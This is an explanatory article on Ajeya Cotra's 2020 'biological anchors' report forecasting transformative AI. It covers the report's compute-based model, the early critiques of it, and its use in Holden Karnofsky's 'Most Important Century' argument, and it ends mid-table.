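# The influence of the biological anchors report on AI risk strategy and forecasting

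## What the 2020 report forecast and how

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, on when artificial intelligence might become powerful enough to transform the world economy. Cotra used the human brain, and the evolution that produced it, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. She then projected when a company or a government could afford that much. Her central estimate was about 2050. The report and its model became known as Bio Anchors, after the biological quantities that anchor the estimates.

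Cotra released the draft in September 2020 as four online documents, with a spreadsheet and code that let readers substitute their own numbers. She wrote at the top that it was a work in progress and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She also asked readers not to post single graphs from it on social media.

### Open Philanthropy and the earlier forecasts

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, makes grants in several fields and began funding work on the risks of advanced AI around 2015. Cotra had studied electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. She founded a student group there for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

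In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder and longtime leader, estimated in a post that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* lists the post among the pieces that explain why the organisation entered the field. In a 2021 interview with podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra said that testing Karnofsky's claim was loosely a focus of her report, because a plausible case for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years would affect how Open Philanthropy divided its money. She also said the organisation had been betting on such a case before she did the work. The report therefore supported a position its sponsor already held, so later decisions that fit its forecast may not have resulted from it.

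Public forecasts based on the brain were even older. The best known came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Cotra also named the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky when talking to Filan. Forecasters estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, then extrapolated the falling price of computing to find when a machine that powerful would cost $1,000 or $10,000. As Cotra recalled, these forecasts tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030.

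Cotra thought earlier forecasts, which compared hardware with the brain, left out the largest use of computation. A computer as powerful as a brain is of little use without a program that makes it behave like one. In machine learning, the search for that program is called training, and it can take vastly more computation than running the finished program. Cotra's main addition to the earlier work was a thorough public estimate of how much computation training would take. She also hoped to fill a gap in the debate. In her experience, people tended either to expect human-level AI any day, because hardware had nearly caught up with the brain, or to put it some 70 years off, because deep learning would not suffice. If training needed a great deal of computation, but not a hopelessly large amount, that was a reason to spread probability over the decades in between.

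### What Cotra set out to date

Transformative AI, or TAI, is software with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra measured this effect by economic growth: TAI would speed growth up about tenfold, so the world economy would double in two and a half years instead of the current 25 or so. The definition doesn't specify how the software works. Cotra described TAI to Filan as a slightly broader concept than artificial general intelligence, by which she meant a program that matches human performance at every task people can do.

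For the calculation, she needed a more concrete target, so she chose a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it. She estimated when the computation to train it would become affordable, and used that year as a stand-in for the year TAI arrives. TAI might arrive earlier if a collection of specialised systems transformed the economy, or later if suitable training data were scarce.

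The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Cotra took the training run for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, as the largest of 2019. It used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million.

Training compute alone understates progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. If methods have become four times as efficient since 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP equals 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, with 2020 as the base year.

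### The compute needed with the methods of 2020

The first of the model's four parts is a probability distribution over the training compute that a transformative model would have needed with 2020 architectures and algorithms. It starts from work by Joe Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, who estimated that matching the human brain takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. He reached this figure largely by counting the operations at synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of perhaps one to ten FLOP.

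Cotra estimated that a transformative model would use ten times as much computation, about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much information as a person processes in one second. A transformative model might not need every human ability, which was a reason to choose a lower figure. But engineered products are usually worse than natural ones on at least some measures, and she gave this more weight. Cameras, for instance, are worse than eyes in resolution, size and cost to make.

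To get from running a model to training it, she used this formula:

Training compute = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the FLOP per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The term in brackets is the number of attempts the model must learn from. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience needed to determine whether an attempt went well.

Cotra estimated from existing neural networks that a model of this size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. She also estimated that the exponent α was about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many attempts. In one example she set K to 1,700. With that value and a horizon of one year (about 3 × 10⁷ seconds), the formula gives roughly 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, close to her median of about 10³⁸ for long horizons. Her medians are not always this close to the result of multiplying single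 values, because she combined whole distributions.

Horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty for models of this kind. A program that answers customer-service calls can learn from feedback after a few words, or a few minutes at most, but one that proves theorems or writes novels might get a useful signal only after years of subjective effort. Cotra suspected that TAI would need the human ability to learn new skills quickly. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had by her estimate read for the equivalent of 3,000 years and was still far less useful than a person in nearly every job that depends on language. Evolution had selected animals for efficient learning over generations of months or years, so a horizon of that length was a natural first guess.

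Long tasks may not require long training horizons, because human raters can reward a good step long before its results are known, and a model might build long chains of reasoning from short steps it has learned separately. Cotra treated horizons from one second to about 32 years as plausible. She split this range into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about one year.

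These three cases are the neural network anchors. The other three are:

- The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra moved the estimate up by three orders of magnitude, mainly because machine learning needs far more examples than people do, and a later correction raised it further.
- The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized running cost and the long horizon, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸.
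- The evolution anchor adds up the computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons: some 10²⁵ FLOP a second for 10¹⁶ seconds.

The table gives each anchor's median and weight. Its last two columns list the assumptions about algorithmic progress, the second part of the model.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction |
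|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| More than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% | not applicable | not applicable |

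Cotra presented the weights as judgements. She called the long-horizon case a "naive" default that erred on the cautious side, and gave an 80% probability that it or something requiring less compute would work, though she could see how another person might say one-third. She put a 10% probability on the requirement being above every anchor, but thought 25% was defensible. She gave medium horizons the most weight because she expected human feedback and similar techniques to shorten the natural horizon, though probably not to seconds.

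If about as much compute as AlphaStar used were enough for TAI, some company would probably have built it already, so Cotra ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and had little effect on the other anchors.

Cotra told Filan that even after this correction, the combined distribution spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Any plausible error in the price of chips would be far smaller, so the forecast depends most on the choice of anchors and weights.

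### Algorithms, prices and budgets

Cotra spent less time on the other three parts, which concern trends. Her main source for algorithmic progress was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained successive image-recognition models and found that matching the 2012 system AlexNet took 44 times less compute by 2019, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI, with halving times of two to three and a half years, because she reasoned that researchers can tune their methods directly to an image benchmark but not yet to a transformative model. She also capped the total gain, most tightly for the anchors with the lowest compute requirements, since these have less room for improvement.

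The third part is the price of compute. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that the price would halve every two and a half years until a dollar bought 10²⁴ FLOP. Prices had fallen more slowly between 2008 and 2018, but they had fallen faster for much longer before that, through more than one change in the type of hardware. She also expected chips designed for deep learning to bring a one-time gain of about sixfold.

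Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute later collected Cotra's comments on the reliability of these inputs. Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. She considered the hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of her estimates because she had not read the semiconductor industry's technical reports or interviewed a hardware expert. She trusted these forecasts only to about 2040.

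The last part is willingness to spend. Cotra expected spending on the most expensive training run to rise rapidly to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years. According to a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, she capped this spending at 1% of the gross domestic product of the world's largest economy, with the Manhattan Project as one of her precedents. She assumed that economy would grow by 3% a year.

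### From a requirement to a year

Spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar gives the physical compute that a developer can afford. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecast with the same components, calls this product "physical FLOP". Multiplying it by the gain from algorithmic progress gives the affordable effective compute, and one rule then joins the four parts:

Probability of TAI by year Y = probability that the 2020 requirement is no larger than the effective compute affordable in year Y

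Because each anchor has its own rate of algorithmic progress, the model makes this comparison separately for each anchor and takes a weighted average of the results. It assigns a 10% probability to the requirements being higher than every anchor and counts that 10% as no TAI this century, an assumption Cotra called somewhat conservative.

The medium-horizon anchor, which carries the most weight, shows how a date comes out. Its median requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. In 2025 the assumed budget of $1 billion buys 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹⁷ = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The requirement is 75 million times larger, a gap of about 26.2 doublings. For simplicity, let algorithmic progress also start in 2025. Each year then brings:

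- 0.4 of a doubling from cheaper compute (one every 2.5 years)
- 0.5 from higher spending (one every 2 years)
- 0.5 from better algorithms (one every 2 years)

At a total of 1.4 doublings a year, the required 26.2 doublings take 18.7 years, which gives a date of late 2043. The cap on spending, 1% of gross domestic product, delays this slightly. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so with 3% annual growth the cap is about $400 billion in 2042. A budget that starts at $1 billion and doubles every two years reaches the cap that same year. After that, spending grows only as fast as the economy, and affordable effective compute grows by about 0.94 doublings a year. The last 1.9 doublings therefore take two years, and the required compute becomes affordable in 2044. In some versions of the inputs, spending doubles every two and a half years instead, which delays the date by only about a year.

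Under the medium-horizon anchor, there is a 50% chance that the compute needed to train TAI will be affordable by 2044, which adds 15 percentage points to the overall probability of TAI by that year. The same calculation gives a median of about 2037 for the short-horizon anchor and about 2063 for the long-horizon anchor. Two people who agreed on every trend in chips, budgets and algorithms could still have median forecasts about 25 years apart if they disagreed about how long a model must run before it gets feedback.

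### The headline numbers

With all the anchors combined, the model's probability of TAI was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI. The probability reached 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Cotra's own probability of TAI by 2036, the year implied by Karnofsky's post, was about 15%, compared with his threshold of 10%.

Cotra adjusted the model's results to reach her final view. She thought its probability of TAI was too high for the next few years, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could get in the way, and too low for the distant future, by which time researchers would probably have found routes to TAI other than scaling up the methods of 2020. She set her median at 2050, a round number that did not suggest more precision than the estimates had.

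This rounding explains most of the disagreement among later accounts. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a 50% chance by 2052, which is the model's raw output. The 2053 date in other accounts probably comes from a slightly different reading of the same curve. Hadshar and her co-authors put the model's probability for 2050 at 46% rather than 47%, and a curve that rises one or two points a year from there reaches 50% two or three years later. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), rounded the other way and told general readers that the chance was more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. All these figures describe the same forecast, and the differences between them are trivial compared with the uncertainty in the model, but Cotra herself gave 2050 as the median.

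## First reviews of the draft, 2020–2021

Cotra (2020) announced the report on 18 September 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum for people interested in reasoning and AI risk. The post linked to a Google Drive folder. Ought, a nonprofit that built forecasting tools, had connected the Python model to its Elicit platform, where readers could see their own forecast next to those of Cotra, her colleague Tom Davidson and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI.

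### What it meant to be a draft

Cotra had written most of the text before July and had not yet worked in all the feedback she had received since. She had put most of her effort into the model's structure and described the particular estimates as still very much in flux, which was partly why she asked people not to spread the key graphs. One reader objected that anyone could share a public post. Ben Pace, who helped run the forum, understood her request to be about one-line summaries on sites such as Twitter, and she confirmed this. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, left the graphs out of the summary he posted under the announcement.

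The report spread slowly at first. A moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum found it well after its release and copied the announcement to the forum in December, but nobody commented. When a LessWrong reader offered to hold back his objections until the official release, Cotra told him not to wait, because she was prioritizing other projects and the release could take a long time. People cited the draft instead. A mirror of the LessWrong post lists more than 150 later posts and comments that link to the post, the latest from July 2026, though this count includes duplicates across the two forums and a link shows only that the writer knew of the report. Still, numbers that Cotra had called provisional became the common reference point, and she announced her change of mind in a separate post in 2022.

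In a discussion titled *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter who claimed some inside knowledge recalled that around 2020 Open Philanthropy's view, if it had one, was a median of about 30 years, which was also Cotra's forecast. If this one recollection is right, her unofficial report was close to what the organisation believed, despite her disclaimer about its institutional view. *Biological Anchors* later poked fun at the "informal" label on a document 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

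### David Roodman's review

Open Philanthropy kept a public folder of reviews of the report. David Roodman, an economist who advised the organisation, reviewed an earlier version in April 2020, before the report's release, and his review was added to the folder in September 2022. In another review, *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022), Jennifer Lin questioned whether the architectures of the day would scale to AGI at all.

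Roodman's main criticism was about how the report combines its anchors. Cotra had averaged their probability curves, giving some weight to several frameworks that contradict one another. Roodman called this approach ecumenical and found it pragmatic and humble, but thought it threw information away. All the frameworks estimate the same quantity, so in principle they should agree. In Bayesian statistics, someone with several independent measurements of one quantity instead multiplies the probability curves together at every point, then rescales the result so that it totals one.

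A simplified case with two anchors shows how much this matters. Suppose the short-horizon anchor puts the requirement at 10³¹ FLOP, the long-horizon anchor puts it at 10³⁸, and the two have equal weight. Each is a normal distribution over orders of magnitude with a standard deviation of two, which is narrower than Cotra's real distributions.

| | Averaging the curves | Multiplying the curves |
|---|---|---|
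| Centre | 10³⁴·⁵ FLOP | 10³⁴·⁵ FLOP |
| Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Probability that less than 10³¹ FLOP is enough | 25% | 0.7% |
| Probability of a requirement within one order of magnitude of the centre | 9% | 52% |

Averaging leaves two peaks with little probability between them. Multiplying puts most of the probability in that gap, at values that are unlikely under either anchor alone but fit the two together best. Multiplying also gives more weight to more precise estimates. If the short-horizon anchor had a standard deviation of one instead of two, the combined centre would move to 10³²·⁴ FLOP. The third row matters most to a funder worried about early arrival, because averaging leaves a one-in-four chance that a comparatively small training run is enough, while multiplying nearly rules it out.

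When the review became public, several readers replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses about the first transformative model, not measurements, and that a model that learns from feedback after seconds differs from one that needs a year. Shah had similarly read the weights in 2020 as the probability that each path is the cheapest one that works. On that reading, averaging is correct, and multiplying would produce a confident forecast of a model that neither hypothesis describes.

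Roodman used the multiplication to argue that Cotra should look for the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks, not as a rule to apply mechanically. He proposed a reconciliation with two levels of training. On the inner level, a single network adjusts its parameters, as an animal learns while it grows up. On the outer level, researchers search for good hyperparameters, the design choices they fix before training starts, much as evolution selected for good brains. Each outer step requires a complete run of the inner level. The lifetime and evolution anchors then become parts of one calculation instead of competing answers. The objection about averaging does not undermine this proposal.

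### Comments on LessWrong

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He objected to the genome anchor, which treats the genome as the counterpart of a model's trained parameters. In his view, the genome corresponds to the hyperparameters, an adult's synapses to the trained parameters, and one human lifetime to an entire training run. Researchers would then need perhaps 10 to 100 runs to find good settings, though he admitted that this range wasn't based on anything in particular. Another commenter worked out that this would put the compute required only one or two orders of magnitude above the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave a 5% weight, and estimated by eye that it would mean a 50% chance of TAI by about 2035.

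Shah also dropped the genome anchor, because he doubted that the usual relation between parameters and data would hold for such a compact model. But within weeks of the report's release, he had put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and, with a few modifications, adopted the resulting curve as his personal forecast, with a median of about 2055. He said he rarely found a quantitative model convincing enough to do this. His newsletter covered the report on 14 October.

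Some of his changes moved the forecast earlier and others moved it later. He shifted weight from long horizons to short and medium ones, arguing that even if a scientist needs a full working year to produce one useful data point, that is 2,000 hours, or about 7 × 10⁶ seconds, near the bottom of Cotra's long-horizon range. But he thought $1 billion was too much to expect for a single training run by 2025. If a whole project cost ten times its final run, it would cost $10 billion, about 40% of Google's yearly research budget. He also allowed extra time for making a model reliable and aligned, and for a possible public backlash.

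Other readers tested individual assumptions:

- Asya Bergal questioned one of Cotra's sanity checks. Cotra had argued that if her estimate were ten orders of magnitude too low, existing models should be nowhere near the abilities of a fruit fly, and if it were ten too high, they should match primates. Bergal asked whether this already assumed a particular relation between model size and training compute. Cotra said it did, so the check tests the estimate of model size and leaves the scaling assumption untested.
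- A reader with the username Vaniver asked why the data requirement should rise in direct proportion to horizon length. Cotra agreed that the form of the relation was a big source of uncertainty. She said it had already led her to put more weight on short horizons and on requirements above every anchor.
- Vaniver also doubted the cap on spending at 1% of the largest country's economy, since multinational companies draw on the whole world's. Cotra had considered using world output, but would then have lowered the percentage, because coordination across the world is harder.

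One commenter rejected the draft's comparison of brains with deep learning models, arguing that the two run different kinds of algorithm, so matching them on computation is of little help in predicting when either kind will produce TAI. The commenter praised the effort but did not appreciably change their forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a much longer case against the method in late 2021.

### Kokotajlo's earlier date

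Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, was the report's most persistent early critic. His own median forecast was about 2032. He nevertheless told Cotra in February 2021, in a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *AMA: Ajeya Cotra, researcher at Open Phil*, that the report was by far the best thing on the topic he knew of, and that he explained his own view as hers with exceptions.

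One exception concerned Cotra's decision to lower the probability of low compute requirements, partly because AI was earning so little. Kokotajlo answered that the evidence also counted against very high requirements, since the deep learning boom was smaller than one would expect if TAI were one order of magnitude away, but much bigger than if it were fifteen away. Cotra replied that she had already allowed for this by giving the most demanding anchors less weight. In the 2021 thread, the writer Gwern Branwen offered another explanation for the low revenue, that most organisations are too slow to rebuild their work around a new technology. Cotra agreed in part, but still inferred that the profits could not have been huge, or more programmers would have moved into the field.

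The two also disagreed about horizon length. Kokotajlo found it plausible that a scaled-up GPT-3, trained only to predict the next piece of text, could be transformative. Cotra thought this possible but expected TAI to need training on longer horizons. She told him that her model could represent his view if he put most of the weight on the short-horizon anchor and narrowed its range to 0.1–30 seconds.

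He then asked her to suppose that TAI had arrived in 2025 and to say what she had got wrong. She answered that a horizon of about one token (the small chunk of text a language model predicts at each step) and a model of about 10 trillion parameters had probably been enough. She would also have been wrong to dismiss a very sudden takeoff and to give so much weight to AI's low revenue. The system would probably be a scaled-up predictor of language or code, perhaps with some simple planning or search, and it might quickly train stronger successors.

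Cotra's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much computation that scenario would require. Ten trillion parameters is 30 times fewer than her median, which cuts the computation per second about 30-fold and the number of training examples about 15-fold. Shortening the horizon from 32 seconds to one cuts the total by another factor of 32. Together these changes reduce the short-horizon requirement from 10³¹ FLOP to about 7 × 10²⁶. Under the model's assumptions, about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute would be affordable in 2025. TAI in that year would therefore have shown that her inputs were wrong, but it would have been consistent with her framework. This helps explain how Kokotajlo could admire the report and disagree with its date by 18 years.

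Cotra thought the gap between 2032 and 2050 was very important and worth resolving. She said the difference would change Open Philanthropy's priorities, and that the organisation was trying projects that might persuade it of much shorter timelines. Some disagreements arose because one person knew facts that the other did not, for instance about hardware. For more complicated disagreements, she suggested a careful survey of people whose judgement the other side already trusted.

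Kokotajlo made his case in a March 2021 post, "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" (an OOM is an order of magnitude). He asked what people could build with the ideas of 2020 if they had a trillion times as much computing power, and sketched several projects, such as enormous versions of existing game-playing and language systems. He argued that if at least one of these would very probably be transformative, then most of the probability for how much compute transformative AI requires belongs within the next 12 orders of magnitude, and a good share of it in the first few, which bigger budgets and cheaper chips would soon cover. Twelve orders of magnitude above AlphaStar is 10³⁵ FLOP. In Cotra's model, the anchors with medians below that figure carry 65% of the weight, and each has a tail above it, so she left a substantial chance that even this much compute would not be enough. The post gave readers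 a vivid way to test their own distributions, though the strength of its argument depends on how confident they are that these untried projects would be transformative.

In a later review for LessWrong's vote on the best posts of 2020, Kokotajlo compared the framework to the physical models climate scientists use, which he considered better than extrapolating from past temperatures. He thought everyone should derive their timeline from some variation of Cotra's model rather than average her forecast with others. Someone who believed that data was the bottleneck could still use the model by raising the 2020 compute requirement and adding a trend for data collection. But a framework flexible enough to represent almost any view gives little reason to prefer one. Matthew Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, called the report the most useful he had seen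 but doubted that it should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. Cotra may not have objected, since she had told Filan in 2021 that people should remain very uncertain after reading it.

### What Cotra changed

Cotra's largest documented revision came before the release. In a February 2020 presentation, she set the lifetime anchor at about as much computation as a brain performs in one human lifetime, and the combined distribution had two distinct humps. By September she assumed about 1,000 times as much, which left only a modest bump. She explained that the original figure had come to seem much less likely, and did not credit a reviewer for the change.

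After the release, an intern at Open Philanthropy fixed a few numerical inconsistencies and added an anchor called GPT-N to represent a view held by Kokotajlo and others. The anchor assumes that a transformative model has the same horizon as GPT-3 and follows the same scaling laws. According to Cotra, this anchor gives a median of 2040 if her other assumptions stay the same. The intern left Cotra's best-guess inputs unchanged, so the new anchor did not change the headline forecast.

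The genome anchor kept its 10% weight despite criticism from Byrnes and Shah, and the model continued to average its anchors. Bergal had also suggested replacing the fixed rates of algorithmic progress with a broad distribution. Cotra agreed that this was the right technique and listed it among the most important directions for further research, but the draft kept the fixed rates.

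## The public case for transformative AI this century, 2021

While readers on LessWrong debated the draft's weights and horizons, Karnofsky used it in an argument for the general public. His "Most Important Century" series appeared on his blog, Cold Takes, from the summer of 2021. He argued that this could be the most important century humanity ever has, because it may bring AI that speeds up science and technology enough to make the world unrecognisable. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said one motive was that he and his colleagues were making "really big decisions" based on this belief. He also wanted to state the case clearly enough for someone to refute it.

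### The argument step by step

Karnofsky's own summary, *The "most important century" blog post series*, begins with the distant future, when a civilization with enough technology could spread through the galaxy and last for billions of years, perhaps populated by "digital people", conscious minds that run as software. This future could be wonderful or terrible. Many people would accept that it might happen in some remote era, so the summary turns next to how quickly it could arrive. For most of history, more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. That loop broke about two centuries ago, when rising wealth stopped leading to larger populations. AI that produced ideas by itself could restore it.

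He called such AI PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, because it would do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He counted PASTA as transformative AI, which he defined loosely as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, whereas Cotra had specified a tenfold rise in economic growth. In the third step of his argument, he used Bio Anchors as the main evidence that PASTA would probably arrive this century. In the remaining two steps, he answered the objection that all this is too wild to believe and warned that nobody is ready for it.

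Karnofsky also used the forecast as the first step in a longer estimate. He put the chance of something like PASTA by 2100 at about two thirds. If it came, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he saw at least a 50% chance that whatever took over could create a stable, galaxy-wide civilization. Using 50% for each of these steps gives about a 33% chance that humans lose their central role and a 17% chance that both outcomes occur, close to the 15–30% he quoted for this being the most important century in one sense or another. With a 20% chance of PASTA by 2100, the results would fall to 10% and 5%. Only the PASTA forecast had a quantitative model behind it, and the two later probabilities are round guesses.

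A chain of inferences like this is easy to attack. *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's "most important century"* objected that Karnofsky never defined importance well enough to compare two centuries, and that a long series of fuzzy inferences can mislead even when each step looks plausible. These objections apply more to the claim about the century than to the forecast of AI, which has a date and a loose definition.

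### The evidence beside Bio Anchors

Karnofsky took his dates from Cotra's report and a survey of AI researchers. He used his other arguments to decide how strong that evidence had to be. A sceptic could argue, for instance, that humans have been around for 500 to 50,000 centuries, so if the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky replied that anyone who expects humanity to settle the galaxy eventually must already think we live near the beginning. By his estimate, this still left a prior about 100 times lower than his own figures.

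The table shows the probabilities as Karnofsky (2021), in *AI timelines*, reported them on 7 September.

| Evidence | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Bio Anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's conclusion | more than 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

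The survey was AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which Katja Grace, John Salvatier and others conducted among machine learning researchers. The figures in the table come from answers about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They match Karnofsky's own figures almost exactly, but he gave this little weight. As Karnofsky (2021) explained in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, a different subset of respondents, asked when all occupations could be automated, gave a median of about 2138, almost 80 years later. Respondents also expected machines to automate AI research only around 2104, even though it is one of the tasks machines were supposed to have mastered by 2061. He concluded that the researchers hadn't thought very hard about the questions. Both observations came from Cotra's report, so Bio Anchors also influenced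 how he interpreted the survey, his other source of dates.

Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague, supplied the third row. He asked what someone should believe who knew only how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not succeeded. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance of an event from its past record. After n failures in a row, the rule gives this probability that the next attempt succeeds:

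1 / (n + 2)

If each year since the field's founding in 1956 counts as an attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The chance of AGI in the next year is then 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 is about 20%. But the same rule implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which Davidson considered absurd. He compared AGI with other ambitious technologies and settled on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. The chance of success after n failures then becomes 1 / (n + 300). The chance of another 16 years of failure is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, or 363/379, which leaves a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

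Calendar years may be the wrong unit when effort is growing quickly. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose to 8% when he counted growth in researcher-years, and to 15% when he counted growth in the largest training run. After weighing these versions together and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. His range for 2100 was 5% to 35%.

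This was only a partly independent check on Cotra. For the version based on training runs, Davidson used her draft's figures for the past and future price of compute, the upper end of future spending and the compute used by evolution. The other two versions, which gave 4% and 8%, did not depend on her numbers, so the overlap raised his final estimate by a few points at most.

Karnofsky used Davidson's result as a prior, a starting point before anyone looks at the details of AI. He found it lower than his own probabilities "but not much lower". That is plainly true for 2036, but the gaps are larger for the later dates. Moving from 13% to 50% by 2060 requires evidence about seven times as likely if transformative AI arrives by then as if it does not. Moving from 20% to two thirds by 2100 requires a factor of eight. Evidence of that strength isn't extraordinary, but almost all of it had to come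 from Bio Anchors, since Karnofsky half distrusted the survey.

Karnofsky used long-run economic growth for a similar purpose. Roodman had fitted a model to the whole of economic history, in which growth mostly accelerates, and the model projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He warned that it fitted the industrial revolution imperfectly and that readers should take the projection loosely, so Karnofsky used it only to answer people who think steady growth rules out a sudden change.

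Karnofsky disclosed that many of the reports he cited came from Open Philanthropy, where he was co-chief executive. He stressed that outside experts had reviewed several of them, including Bio Anchors, but admitted that there was no field of AI forecasting that could confirm or reject his claims. He compared waiting for such a field to ignoring the first COVID-19 cases.

*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a constructive critique from 2022, checked Karnofsky's figures against his sources. It counted six of his nine main references as Open Philanthropy analyses, but found his readings accurate and his conclusions reasonable. It mainly criticized him for not stating how much weight he gave each source. A simple average of the first three rows in the table gives 57% for 2100, so his two-thirds estimate is neither a simple average nor the output of any single model.

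### Bounding instead of pinpointing

In his lay summary of Bio Anchors in the series, Karnofsky called it the most informative forecast he knew of. He translated horizon length into "task type", meaning how much computation a model needs to try a task once, and noted that reviewers disputed this part more than any other. He thought Cotra had probably placed transformative AI too late, since researchers might well find something more efficient than brute-force training. But he preferred to put the burden of proof on surprising claims, including his own, so his public dates were slightly later than hers.

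Readers who saw the report's flaws often could not see why Karnofsky relied on it, so he wrote a follow-up for them, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He began by granting most of their criticisms. Cotra's calculation treats transformative AI as the product of one enormous training run on long, difficult tasks, and Karnofsky thought it would almost certainly not happen that way. He expected useful narrow systems to attract money and data, spread through the economy and gradually broaden, until some combination of them could automate enough of science to be transformative.

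He also conceded that compute was probably not the only obstacle. A developer might have enough chips and still fail to set up training in which a model gets a huge number of tries at something like scientific research, or an idea from neuroscience might make most of the compute unnecessary. Cotra had left out influences that were almost certain to matter, so her median was not a best guess at a particular number in the way a climate model's output is. Climate modelers try to include every major influence on temperature.

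He thought a claim about how the situation would change over the century still held up. In 2021 nobody could afford to train a model as large as a human brain on the hardest tasks. Cotra projected that within several decades developers could afford nearly any training run that anyone had seriously proposed as necessary. If something else then held AI back, there would be strong incentives and plenty of time to fix it. This let him say which forecasts would surprise him, even though he couldn't say which year was most likely. He relied on the same distinction when he answered Yudkowsky's attack on the report.

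He reached each probability by judging how surprised he would be:

- **2060:** He would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most topics he would translate that into 60–65%, but he reduced it to 50% because of the burden of proof.
- **2100:** He would be significantly surprised, which he put at two thirds. By then Cotra projected enough compute to repeat the work of all animal brains in history, and 80 years is longer than programmable computers have existed.
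- **2036:** He could imagine concrete ways for it to happen, but each seemed to need several uncertain things to go right. He settled on at least 10%.

The 2036 figure repeated the threshold from his 2016 post, so Bio Anchors can at most explain why he kept it. Still, he wrote that his beliefs about all three statements were largely based on Cotra's analysis.

### Which bounds the calculation supports

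He also said how far an estimate could differ from his before he stopped sympathising with it. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* quotes the ranges Cotra had considered defensible for two of the same years.

| Year | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with | Range Cotra thought defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
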